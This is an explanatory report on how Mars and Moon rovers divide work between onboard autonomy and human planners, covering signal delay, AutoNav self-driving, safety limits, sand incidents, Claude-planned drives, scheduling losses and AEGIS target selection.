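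The rover team worked out the general geology but nearly missed the xenoliths, pieces of the Earth's mantle that magma had carried to the surface. These were everywhere, and the Tiger Team noticed them almost at once. The rover team had photographed some at its third stop but mistook them for minerals that had filled old gas bubbles. It corrected the mistake only after seeing better examples at its last stop. Later that day, the scientists realised they were sitting a metre from a xenolith seven centimetres across, but they had to ignore it because it wasn't on the rover's route.

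Yingst and colleagues say the Tiger Team did better because its members could pick up samples and turn them over, kept observing as they walked, and had more time to think. Wheels can't explain the difference, since the "rover" also walked, and expertise can't easily explain it, given the reshuffling.

The most surprising finding is that the rover team was short of thinking time, even though it typically waited only five minutes for data and never more than fifteen. A delay this long would be trivial for a Mars mission. But the team had to choose each observation, order it, wait for the images, study them and decide what to do next. It rarely had time to examine a full panorama before committing to a route, and some of its data never influenced any decision. By the time it had the three images it needed to pick a close-up target on one boulder, the Tiger Team had finished there and left.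 The conference abstract *Testing Science-Driven Methodologies for Semi-Autonomous Rovers on the Moon* concluded that planning observations had significantly cut into the time for analysing them and so made the data less useful.

Faster communication would therefore not have solved the problem, and could make it worse by delivering more data to the same few people. Yingst and colleagues rejected taking scientists out of operations, because their involvement improves the data. They recommended better tools for sorting incoming data, software on the rover to select some targets (as in a later test by Dobrea, 2025), and time for interpretation separate from daily planning.

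The Tiger Team made mistakes too. It probably misidentified calcite as gypsum, and it rejected the idea, later supported by X-ray analysis, that a mound of sandstone had slumped from the cliff above. Its members couldn't agree on what the uppermost layer was. They also settled on an overall explanation so early that Yingst and colleagues suspected it had biased them. Their extra time let them pursue more hypotheses, both right and wrong.

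The New Mexico test didn't produce a ratio. Yingst and colleagues argued that counting completed tasks measures efficiency, and that scientific discovery is a process that is hard to quantify. They were also cautious about their own comparison because the Tiger Team visited more places than the rover team, and in a different order. Both teams took part in the debriefing that compared their interpretations, so nobody assessed the interpretations blind.

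### Looking first and sampling later

Later GHOST tests still limited the rover team to the data a rover could collect, but changed the order of its decisions. In a square kilometre of desert in Utah's Canyonlands region, one team used a "linear" method. It examined each place on arrival and had to decide at once whether to take a sample. Ruby Schauffler, the undergraduate who acted as its rover, explains in *My Life as a Martian Rover* that she could visit each point only once. Another team began with a reconnaissance pass, or walkabout, in which it surveyed the whole area with cameras and other remote instruments. It then returned to a short list of targets for close study and sampling. Curiosity's team had used the same approach at the Pahrump Hills outcrop on Mars.

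*Determining Efficient Rover Science Protocols for Robotic Sample Selection* (Yingst, Bartley and colleagues, 2017) reports that the walkabout team needed 56 sols and the linear team 69, although the walkabout team covered the same ground twice. The paper gives the saving as about 25%, but 13 sols out of 69 is 19%. The organisers calculated the sol counts by converting each action in the desert into the time it would take on Mars. They allowed for each sol about an hour of remote observation, plus either a drive of 50 to 100 metres or a session with the instruments that touch the rock.

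The saving makes sense because some actions take much longer than others. In a later test in the series, drilling was counted as taking five sols, while a set of images and a drive fitted into one. A quick first look can therefore save time overall if it prevents even one unnecessary drilling.

The decisions also improved. The walkabout team learned early how the rocks fitted together, had more time to discuss them and felt more confident in its conclusions. The linear team, under pressure to decide on the spot, collected less suitable samples. A better order of decisions therefore recovered some of what a rover team loses by not being at the site. It is unclear how much, because the walkabout team's confidence doesn't show that its conclusions were accurate, and only one team used each method. The walkabout approach probably helps most when a team can take only a few expensive samples from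 many nearby targets. Beaty and colleagues also concluded that their Utah results broadly supported the approach, particularly for mapping rock layers.

Planning further ahead did not bring the same benefit. *Testing Rover Science Protocols to Identify Possible Biosignatures on Mars* (Yingst, Bartley and colleagues, 2022) compared two teams of two at four small sites near Utah's Grassy Mountains. One team had to follow a sol-by-sol plan based mainly on images from above, and had to take any extra sols from its later work. The other could adjust its plan as data arrived. The fixed plan took 55 sols and the flexible one took 56.

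The fixed plan also had problems at the first site, where the rocks looked so promising that the team had to rework its sampling strategy. At the second site, a supposed fracture turned out to be an illusion created by the terrain and its shadows. The team then felt constant pressure to reach the last site, which it had ranked highest in advance, and chose one sampling spot there from only two sols of data. In the end, it was less confident in its samples and interpretations than the flexible team. Both teams skipped a reconnaissance pass because they judged the sites too small to justify one.

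In experiments at Haughton Crater, researchers also sent robots over ground that people had already explored. *Robotic Follow-up to Human Geological and Geophysical Field Work* (2010) reports that the robots were well suited to testing ideas that people had come up with but had no time to check, and to long, repetitive jobs such as laser scanning and radar surveys.

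## How did signal delay shape what rovers do for themselves?

Operators steered the test rover at Haughton live, but they can't do that with a rover on Mars because signals take too long to arrive. Even with a rover on the Moon, a driver on Earth sees the effect of a command at least 2.6 seconds after giving it. Mars is about 225 million km away on average, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there, and the delay changes as the planets orbit the Sun. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* gives a range of 8 to 21 minutes each way for the rover Curiosity. Rovers can send more data by relaying it through Mars orbiters, but this adds to the delay.

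In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people work a remote manipulator with a delay of a few seconds between command and response. They observed operators making one small movement and then pausing to see its effect, a habit known as move-and-wait. An operator who steers continuously despite the delay reacts to an old position, and so tends to correct the same error twice and overshoot. Move-and-wait avoids this but is slow, because every move adds a full round-trip delay, much as every checkpoint adds a wait to an agent's project.

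The delay to the Moon is short enough for people to drive rovers this way. The Lunokhod crews steered by television pictures that arrived as stills several seconds apart, so the cameras added more delay than the distance did. Lunokhod 1 covered 10.2 km, about a quarter of Lunokhod 2's distance, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Driving was still risky with nearly live control. By the usual account, Lunokhod 2 overheated in May 1973 after its crew drove it into a small crater and dust fell on its radiator.

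Signals take too long to travel between Earth and Mars for people to steer a rover there in real time. At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, Perseverance would cover 11 cm during a signal's round trip to the Moon, but 63 metres during a 25-minute round trip to Mars, so an order to stop would arrive far too late. If its drivers moved it one metre at a time and waited for a picture after each move, every metre would take 24 seconds of driving and 25 minutes of waiting. The rover would cover about 19 metres in eight hours, even if the link to Earth never dropped and the drivers chose each move instantly.

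Mars teams therefore send a plan for a sol or more at a time, and the rover carries it out before anyone on Earth sees the result. In *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020) explain that people can judge the ground for a short drive from images the rover has already sent, but that farther away the images are too coarse and the terrain hides whatever lies behind it. On a long drive, the rover has to assess the ground itself.

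Live control can also fail on the Moon, even though the signal delay is only about a second. Endurance, a proposed Moon rover, would have to drive 2,000 km in about four years, at roughly 1 km per hour. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* rules out steering it from Earth, partly because relay spacecraft would be available only some of the time, so the rover would sometimes have no link.

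### How a rover drives itself

Perseverance's self-driving system is AutoNav, and the part that chooses paths is called ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation. As McHenry and colleagues describe it, the rover repeats a short cycle:

1. Two cameras mounted side by side photograph the ground. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance to the point is *Z* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels. Nearby rocks shift more than distant ones.
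2. The software adds these measurements to a map of the height of the ground around the rover.
3. ENav lays out candidate paths. In the default set that *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes, the rover can make any of 14 turns on the spot (one of which is no turn at all), then follow one of 11 three-metre arcs, then another of 11. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each about six metres long.
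4. ENav gives each path a cost, based on factors such as travel time and roughness, and sorts the list.
5. Starting with the cheapest paths, a safety test takes the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could end up on. From these it calculates limits on how far the rover could tilt, how far its suspension could bend and how close its belly could come to the ground.
6. The rover drives a short arc, typically about a metre, along the cheapest path that ENav has found to be safe.
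7. The software tracks features of the terrain between images taken before and after the move to calculate how far the rover really went. This is visual odometry. If the wheels have turned far enough for a metre and the rover has advanced 60 cm, it has slipped by 40%.

The safety test uses the worst case for each wheel, so no person needs to approve its result. It also allows for position errors by checking a larger patch of ground for each wheel as expected slip and distance along the path increase, because small errors add up. If ENav can't find a safe path in time, it keeps searching. If there is no safe path, the drive ends and people on Earth work out what to do.

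Perseverance runs most of this cycle while its wheels are turning, and a second computer processes the images. McHenry and colleagues calculate that the rover would otherwise drive at less than half the speed. The overlap creates a small delay on board, since the newest images in the map date from two steps before the one ENav is planning. To compensate, the software predicts where the current move will end and checks the next move again just before the rover makes it.

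### The delay stayed the same while computers improved

Signal delay explains why a Mars rover benefits from driving itself, but not why rovers did so little of it for so long, because Sojourner faced the same delay in 1997 as Perseverance does now. Rovers drive themselves more today because self-driving takes less time than it did.

Sojourner had to stop every 13 cm to assess its surroundings, and Spirit and Opportunity every half a metre, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues compare the computing behind each stop in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*. The last column combines collectSPACE's figure for Spirit and Opportunity with the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

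| Rover | Landed | Image points processed per step | Pause per step | Share of distance driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 20 | unknown | unknown |
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | 10,000–50,000 | about 2 minutes | about 5% |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 40,000–200,000 | about 2 minutes | 6.2% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 240,000–1,200,000 | usually none | about 90% |

Curiosity could steer itself around hazards, but doing so slowed it considerably. McHenry and colleagues report that it drives towards a waypoint at about 103 metres per hour when it neither checks for slip nor looks for hazards. Checking for slip with visual odometry reduces this to 46 metres per hour, hazard avoidance alone to 15.7, and both together to 11.3. Every extra hour of driving also took time and power from science. So people usually planned the path themselves across ground they could see, and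 on Curiosity and its predecessors they mainly used self-driving to add some tens of metres at the end. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* adds that small, sharp rocks punched holes in Curiosity's wheels, and that its self-driving system, AutoNav, didn't avoid them.

Older software was also too cautious for rough ground. It treated the rover as a disk wide enough to cover the body at any angle, so it rejected gaps the rover could have fitted through and rocks the rover could have straddled. Where rocks covered 15% of the surface, the software had almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path. ENav checks each wheel separately and can use such gaps.

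Self-driving became Perseverance's normal way to travel. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover covered in its first Mars year (687 Earth days). The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 km, which Opportunity accumulated over 14 years. A later paper by ENav's developers reports that by October 2024 Perseverance had used ENav for about 90% of 32.1 km. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey that cites that paper, ENav increased the average distance driven per day about tenfold.

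*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance did over 90% of its driving autonomously up to December 2025, but that figure probably overstates how much the rover steers itself. In the paper's breakdown by driving mode, the rover avoided obstacles for itself on 75% of the distance, and on 23% it followed a path from Earth exactly, regardless of what its own image processing found. The 90% seems to include stretches where the software mapped the ground while people chose the path. Even 75% is more than ten times Curiosity's share.

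The same breakdown shows that self-driving no longer slows the rover down. Perseverance averaged 93 metres per hour when steering itself and 82 when following a path sent from Earth. These averages don't prove that the software is faster on the same ground, because people may take over where driving is slow anyway, such as on awkward slopes or in the last few metres to a rock.

Self-driving helps most when nobody on Earth is planning, such as at weekends. In spring 2022 the team wanted to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 km away. Over 31 sols the rover covered 5,063 metres, and its software planned 94.8% of the driving. No earlier rover had driven 2 km in that many sols. One stretch of 699.9 metres took three sols, with no human input on the path after the start. But the team had also cut science to a minimum and rearranged other work to free hours for driving, so the software was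 only part of the reason the rover got so far.

A boulder field called Snowdrift Peak was a harder test. In the summer of 2023 Perseverance drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, largely because AutoNav went around rocks that were invisible in the orbital images. A planner on Earth could not have drawn that path in advance. The crossing took six sols of driving, and Tyler Del Sesto, an engineer who worked on AutoNav, estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more sols.

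### What people kept

People still choose the destination and the general route. Before the rapid drive to the delta in 2022, route planners drew up two options. The shorter one crossed a field of sand ripples, but they expected it to take more sols and to stop the rover more often. The project chose the longer route. ENav could not have compared the two, because its candidate paths reach six metres ahead and, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), it looks for hazards no more than 15 metres away.

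People also mark areas the rover must avoid. AutoNav recognises large rocks and steep slopes by their shape, but NASA notes that it doesn't detect sand, so planners draw keep-out zones around sandy ground on the rover's map. They do the same for targets scientists want undisturbed and for sample tubes left on the surface.

Finally, people set limits before each drive, and the rover stops if it exceeds one. Curiosity has the best published record of this. Its planners choose the limits for each drive, or part of a drive, after studying images of the path and how the rover has recently performed nearby. In Curiosity's first seven years, the team sent it 738 drives, and it completed 622. Driving-related protections ended 63 of the other 116, and faults in other systems ended 53. On sol 1789, for instance, the rover's right wheels were in sand while its left wheels were on firmer ground. The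 wheels slipped by up to 78%, the rover turned off its heading, and it stopped when the turn exceeded the limit.

Nearly 16% of the drives ended early, yet Curiosity still covered 91.7% of the distance planned, so supervising it through limits sacrificed fairly little distance. A person set the limits once, beforehand, and the rover applied them within moments. Rankin and colleagues' count doesn't show how many of the 63 stops prevented damage and how many were false alarms.

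A limit can also be wrong for the ground ahead. Perseverance landed with instructions not to drive itself on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a figure based on the worst performance of a test version of Curiosity in pure sand. The limit hardly mattered for three years, but from March to May 2024 the rover reached steeper, rockier ground and could not use AutoNav at all. Engineers ran simulations, raised the limit and changed some of the software. The rover could not have made this decision itself because it had no way to determine whether the limit was stricter than necessary.

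Later that year the planners had to relax a different protection. Perseverance was crossing 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track, which stopped its drives on two sols. For the next drive the planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful position check every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, and the ground had so far been firm. After 26 metres the ground became more varied and visual odometry worked again. Maimone and colleagues count 34 visual odometry failures on this stretch, 42% of the mission's total.

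### Sand

Sand has caused some of the worst rover failures, and neither people nor software reliably predicts them. In 2005 Opportunity sank into a ripple later named Purgatory Dune. Engineers on Earth needed 39 sols of analysis, planning and commands to get it out, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026). In 2009 its twin, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Spirit's wheels had broken through a crust into loose material. Its team had months to study the problem and rehearsed escapes with a test rover on Earth, but could not free it.

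People decided where both rovers went and had plenty of time to think, but this didn't help them avoid the accidents because the images didn't show how the ground would behave under a wheel. A height map doesn't show this either. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that ground can have a safe shape and still be too soft or slippery, and proposes supplementing the existing safety test with a learned estimate of how easily a rover can cross the ground.

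Perseverance's planners made a similar mistake in autumn 2024 on a slope called Summerland Trail. They had expected an easy climb, since the slope was moderate and looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. But the surface was so loose that drive after drive stopped because the wheels were slipping too much. The planners noticed rocks poking through on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would give better grip, and got the rover to it by driving across the slope and in reverse. At another sandy site the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the science team gave up on the bedrock it had hoped to reach.

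These episodes suggest a division of labour between rover and people based on what each can observe. Automatic checks stopped the rover within a short distance once it got into trouble, when people were minutes away by radio and usually not watching. People then worked out why it had slipped and found another way up, which no existing rover software can do. The slip limits made a wrong prediction much less harmful than it had been for Spirit, though they didn't improve the planners' prediction itself.

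### The drives that Claude planned

Human planners normally place waypoints along a rover's route, no more than about 100 metres apart, and AutoNav steers the rover between them. In December 2025, JPL engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, place the waypoints for two drives. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

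The engineers gave Claude data and guidance from their years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor, the drivers divided the route more finely than Claude had because photographs taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Claude hadn't seen those photographs, so the correction shows the value of better information. A planner with only the orbital images might have planned the same route as Claude.

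JPL describes the drives as the first on another world planned by artificial intelligence. That is true of the waypoints, although rovers had been choosing their own short paths since the 1990s. The test can't show whether Claude plans better or worse than a person, because nobody published a human route over the same ground, and two successful drives are too few to reveal rare mistakes. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time spent planning routes, according to Anthropic, which sells the model.

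Claude planned on Earth, and the rover received a list of waypoints as it would have from a person. The signal took just as long to arrive, AutoNav still steered, and the rover would still have stopped and waited if it had met an impassable slope. Faster planning shortens only the part of the overall delay that comes from people's working hours. This could matter a good deal to a team that has to finish a plan before a transmission window closes, but it doesn't make the rover any better able to handle problems while out of contact.

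On a long drive, small errors in Perseverance's estimate of its position accumulate. They are dangerous partly because people mark keep-out zones on a map, and if the rover's position on that map is wrong, it can drive into sand it was meant to avoid. Until February 2026, people on Earth had to correct the error by matching the rover's panoramas to orbital images. On 2 February, after driving itself 159 metres, Perseverance made the correction itself by comparing its pictures with an orbital map that the team had sent up in December. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical positions, and the software accepted the result without confirmation from Earth. Maimone and colleagues expect this ability to allow drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan.

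## What does it cost a Mars rover to wait for people?

Even a rover that can drive a kilometre on one plan has to stop at the end and wait for people to decide what comes next. Signal delay accounts for very little of that wait, since the average round trip of 25 minutes is less than 2% of a sol. The rest depends on when relay orbiters pass over the rover and when people on Earth go to work.

### The Martian night shift

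A rover normally receives its commands in the Martian morning and carries them out during the day. It sends back data through orbiters, which pass over Curiosity three to five times a sol (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016, *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*). The team plans around the "decisional pass", the last one whose data will reach Earth before the next planning shift starts. Before that pass, the rover has to collect anything the team needs to see. It must not drive away afterwards, or the team will be planning with pictures of a place the rover has left.

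During the Martian night, the team checks the rover's condition, studies the data, chooses the next activities, and writes and tests the commands. The rover loses little time when that night falls during working hours on Earth, because it does most of its work by day. But it still gets only one new set of decisions per sol.

Mars and Earth clocks soon drift apart because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. A shift that starts at 8:00 one day has to start at 8:40 the next and 9:20 the day after, and returns to 8:00 after about five weeks. Gaines, Anderson and colleagues explain in a shorter paper with the same title that the teams for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity kept this schedule for only the first three months because it was so exhausting, then worked during the day on Earth.

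The rover's data often arrives too late in the working day for the team to use. The team makes a plan the next day, but by then the Martian morning has passed, so the rover gets its new commands a sol late. The sol in between is a restricted sol, when the team can schedule only activities that don't depend on the rover's latest state and won't change it much, such as watching the sky. Weekends and holidays have a similar effect. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, by Gaines, Doran and colleagues, puts restricted sols at 41% of Curiosity's mission, and instantaneous radio would have prevented very few of them.

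One restricted sol delayed the study of a mineral vein called Catabola, as Gaines, Rabideau and colleagues (2017) recount in *Expressing Campaign Intent to Increase Productivity of Planetary Exploration Rovers*. Curiosity photographed the vein on sol 1439. It spent sol 1440 on observations that needed no chosen target and did not examine the vein until sol 1441. The vein turned out to be rich in boron.

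Perseverance has the same problem despite being much better at driving itself. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) reports that sols without enough recent data made up 18% of its first science campaign, 39% of its second and 42% of its third. Only 50–54% of sols in each campaign advanced the work.

### Where Curiosity's sols went

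To find out what was slowing Curiosity down, Gaines and colleagues interviewed 13 members of its team and went through 67 sols of plans, reports and rover data. The sols came from three campaigns. At Pahrump Hills the rover made a first reconnaissance pass over an outcrop, along Artist's Drive it travelled towards higher ground, and at Marias Pass it studied the boundary between two rock formations. The researchers classified each sol by what it contributed to the campaign:

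| Use of the sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign work | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| Campaign work within a plan for several sols | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Unexpected extra drive | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Little progress after a drive, for lack of data | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Campaign work postponed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nearly empty, because planners ran out of time | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
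| All sols | 19 | 24 | 24 | 67 |

On 32 of the 67 sols, the rover made no substantial progress towards the campaign's goals. Waiting for people directly caused 15 of these, the 12 after drives and the three that were nearly empty. The 13 extra drives were mostly needed because difficult ground hid the route ahead or stopped the rover early, but each took a whole sol because the rover couldn't plan a new route without people. Three of the four postponements were due to a clash with observations of a comet passing Mars, so other science benefited.

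Even on its productive sols, Curiosity spent a lot of time idle because of cautious scheduling. Planners added a margin to already conservative estimates in case an activity overran, and then more time to shut it down if it overran the margin too. Most activities needed neither. The planners were cautious because a rover that uses too much energy may switch into a protective mode and stop work. Gaines and colleagues estimate that the rover had enough spare energy and waking time for another 72 hours of work at Pahrump Hills, 62 on Artist's Drive and 70 at Marias Pass, or about three hours per sol.

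The planners' time was also limited. The rover used its computer 12% less per sol in two-sol plans than in single-sol plans, and 15% less in three-sol plans. People couldn't write and check enough commands in one shift to fill the extra sols.

The study lists five kinds of decision for which the rover had to wait for people:

- choosing exactly which rocks to examine
- planning the next drive
- checking that the rover was stable enough to use its arm
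- responding when an activity failed
- recognising a discovery

This record of how the team worked in 2014 and 2015 doesn't show that only people could make these decisions. AutoNav has since taken over much of the drive planning on Perseverance. Software could plausibly check stability too, because that depends on measurements of the rover and the ground beneath it.

Recognising a discovery is the hardest of the five to hand over. At Marias Pass, the team picked out two pale rocks, Elk and Lamoose, as good examples of their type. The readings showed unexpectedly high silica. No goal in the original plan would have led the rover to return, but the team sent it back to investigate, which took several sols. They concluded that water had brought in the silica during one of the most recent such episodes seen so far in Gale Crater.

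The study covers only three campaigns of a long mission and leaves out drilling. The researchers were also developing software to make rovers less dependent on people, so they had an interest in finding waste, although their counts come from mission records.

### Five decisions in a row

To find out whether an outcrop formed in water, scientists must decide how the rover should approach it, which rock to examine, whether the first readings justify a closer look, where to place the arm, and whether to drill. Each decision depends on data from the step before.

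If every sol begins with a fresh decision, the five decisions take five sols. In a restricted period, when the team can send a fully informed plan only every other sol, the five decisions take ten. If 41% of sols are restricted, as on Curiosity, only 59% can begin with a fresh decision. Each decision then takes an average of 1/0.59, or about 1.7 sols, and all five take about 8.5.

If the rover chooses its own approach and places its own arm, three decisions remain for people, and these add about 5.1 sols. This saves 3.4 sols, or 40%, provided the rover has enough time and energy to fit the extra steps into the remaining sols.

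The saving shrinks if the rover makes worse choices than people would. Let *p* be the added probability of a mistake when the rover decides, and *c* the number of sols needed to correct it. Handing over the decision saves time on average only if

*p* × *c* < 1.7

If a mistake takes five sols to correct, the rover still saves time as long as its error rate is no more than 34 percentage points higher than people's. If it takes 39 sols, as it did to free Opportunity from Purgatory Dune, the limit is about 4 points. If the mistake would end the mission, saving a sol or two isn't worth much added risk.

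### Giving the rover goals

Mission planners normally send a rover a detailed list of commands. In goal-based commanding, they specify the results they want and how much each is worth, and the rover decides what to do and in what order. JPL's Self-Reliant Rovers project tested this approach with planning software described in *Pathogen* (Russino, Gaines et al., 2019).

Scientists could, for example, award ten points for three images of layered rock and two more points for each extra image, up to five images. The planner starts with an empty schedule and tries adding activities that would earn points. It drops any partial schedule that can't beat the best one found so far, or that would run the battery too low. It can stop at any time and use its best plan. In one test, it had a plan for six of ten targets after ten seconds. After 30 seconds it had fitted all ten into seven sols, and after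 two minutes it had shortened the plan to five sols.

For the main trial, three scientists from the Curiosity team used a research rover to survey a test yard at JPL that stood in for a larger area of Mars. They gave the rover goals at three meetings and let it plan its own route, which it changed repeatedly as it learned more about the ground. It finished in six simulated sols, while the engineers estimated that a rover operated like Curiosity would have needed 28. It surveyed 11 places in a week, compared with an estimated three for a rover operated like Curiosity.

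These figures probably exaggerate the advantage. The engineers calculated the 28 sols rather than running the survey the Curiosity way. They assumed at most one place per planning cycle and used the orbit of a relay spacecraft, MAVEN, whose irregular passes would cause more restricted sols than Curiosity had. When the prototype failed, they restarted it from a saved point, whereas on Mars a failure might have meant another wait for Earth.

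The scientists judged that the rover had surveyed every place well enough, though they would sometimes have chosen different observations. A reconnaissance survey is also an easy case, because people can send the rover back to anything it covers badly. Russino and colleagues note that they didn't give the rover the hypotheses behind the requests. It could look for more layered rock, but it couldn't detect when a reading undermined a hypothesis.

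The scientists also wanted the rover to wait for them sometimes, at places they chose. They asked for a way to have it at a particular place when there was a good opportunity for contact with Earth, so that they could direct the work there themselves.

### Letting the rover set its own timetable

Perseverance's On Board Planner takes over much less, only the timing of activities. Engineers reassured scientists with the message "YOU control the content (as always)" (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*).

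The planner mainly recovers the time that people add as padding. If a motor warms up sooner than expected, for instance, the drive and the observation after it can both start early. Any leftover energy can go to activities that people have marked as optional. In one case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had been in use for more than 700 sols and was revising the schedule an average of 16 times a day.

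JPL has reported several gains:

- **Driving.** Earlier starts and longer drives had added nearly 800 metres by late 2024, as Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*. That is about 6% of the 13 km the rover had driven under the planner by January 2025.
- **Extra observations.** Over some 300 sols, 96% of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the rover's activities. Chien (2025), in an earlier talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes this analysis as informal.
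- **Faster recovery.** When attempts to collect a sample failed on sols 942 and 947, the planner switched the rover off at once. This saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge each time, so the rover could try again the next sol instead of spending a sol recharging.

Chien considers the avoided recharge sols more valuable than the extra observations, but he doesn't say how many sols were avoided. Before the planner was in use, Verma and colleagues estimated that it could shorten campaigns of driving and arm work by 25%. The published results show gains but don't yet confirm a saving that large. The planner also does little about restricted sols, because the rover still can't choose what to examine when it reaches a new place.

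### What people risked, and what waiting bought

People who send a fixed list of commands know what the rover will try to do and when, but with the planner they know only the range of things it may do. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers first thought of simulating every way a sol might turn out, but settled for simulating the most likely one and reacting to problems. The engineers also ruled out plans that could branch too far, so that the team would not plan a drive and later find that the rover had drilled instead.

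Some activities dropped out of the schedule because heating took too long for them to fit their time slots. The team also worked with three models of the rover's power use that didn't fully agree. Hazelrig and colleagues write that unfamiliar failures gave experienced operators a "sense of helplessness", which they put up with only because the benefits were so large.

The new system has done little damage so far. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with it, out of 159 for the whole mission over the same period. Six involved failed activities, and none made the team go back to the old method. Careful preparation helped a lot. Development began in 2016, seven years before the planner took over, and more than 150 staff took a training course. In its first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities.

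Waiting also gave people time to think. Pahrump Hills had the lowest share of productive sols of the three Curiosity campaigns, eight out of 19, yet the team generally found it the most satisfying. Gaines and colleagues attribute this partly to a good long-term plan and partly to the reconnaissance pass, which gave scientists weeks or months to absorb what they had found before the rover left the area. The team's satisfaction doesn't prove that the science was better, but the share of productive sols doesn't measure the benefit of having time to think.

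Faster planning could reduce the time a rover loses waiting for people. The Curiosity team started with two shifts totalling 16 hours for each plan, while Perseverance's planning day averages about six and a half hours. A shorter planning day makes it easier to get commands to the rover by the next Martian morning, which avoids some restricted sols. But the scientists interviewed about Curiosity said they needed time to analyse data and weigh their options, much as the rover team in New Mexico did.

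Perseverance drilled its core from Cheyava Falls on sol 1215 under the planner's control. The rover made the observations behind the discovery on five sols between 1178 and 1217, and the planner timed those too, but people had chosen the rock and the measurements.

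## Which scientific judgements have spacecraft made on their own?

Perseverance had chosen many of its own targets on the way to Cheyava Falls, a rock in the pale outcrop Bright Angel. The rover drove 2.44 km to the outcrop between sols 1092 and 1175, and along the way it analysed 112 targets with SuperCam, which turns specks of rock into glowing plasma with a laser and measures their composition from the light. Scientists picked 56 of the targets and the onboard software AEGIS picked the other 56, according to *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024). AEGIS selects what the rover measures, unlike On Board Planner, which only sets when an activity runs.

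### How AEGIS picks a rock

Each laser shot samples a spot one or two millimetres across, so someone has to aim it. Scientists normally choose the spot, but after a drive AEGIS can do so while the rover waits for its next plan. It works in five steps:

1. The rover's navigation cameras take a stereo picture of the new surroundings.
2. A program called Rockster finds edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, each of which may be a rock.
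3. AEGIS measures the size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance of each candidate. It discards those that are too small, out of range or in an unsafe direction.
4. It ranks the rest by criteria that scientists have set. Perseverance's default criteria favour pale outcrop, because bedrock is usually paler than the loose material around it.
5. It marks the centre of the best target and points the instrument there. SuperCam then typically fires 300 times.

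Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since 2016 with a similar instrument, ChemCam. According to JPL, the rover drove 13 metres on sol 1400, then picked out a bright outcrop and fired ChemCam at nine points on it within 30 minutes of photographing it.

According to JPL, more than 93% of the targets AEGIS chose in its first year on Curiosity were of the kind the scientists preferred, whereas pointing the instrument blindly would have achieved about 24%. Over the first four years, the figures were more than 86% for AEGIS and less than 20% for blind pointing. Blind pointing is a fair comparison when nobody on Earth has a picture to work from, but the figures don't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist looking at the same picture. They also measure only whether AEGIS found the right type of material, not whether that material was worth studying.

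AEGIS also increased the amount of data ChemCam collected, raising its average from 255 laser shots per sol to 311. That is a 22% increase, though JPL describes it as 25%.

AEGIS's mistakes have done little harm. Where there is little outcrop and the loose rocks are small and dark, it sometimes selects the pale soil between them, which still gives scientists a usable soil measurement. After one drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and the Sun in the picture. The glare left AEGIS with few candidate targets, and it rejected them all because it couldn't estimate their distance reliably. The team lost that observation and aimed the camera away from the west on later sols.

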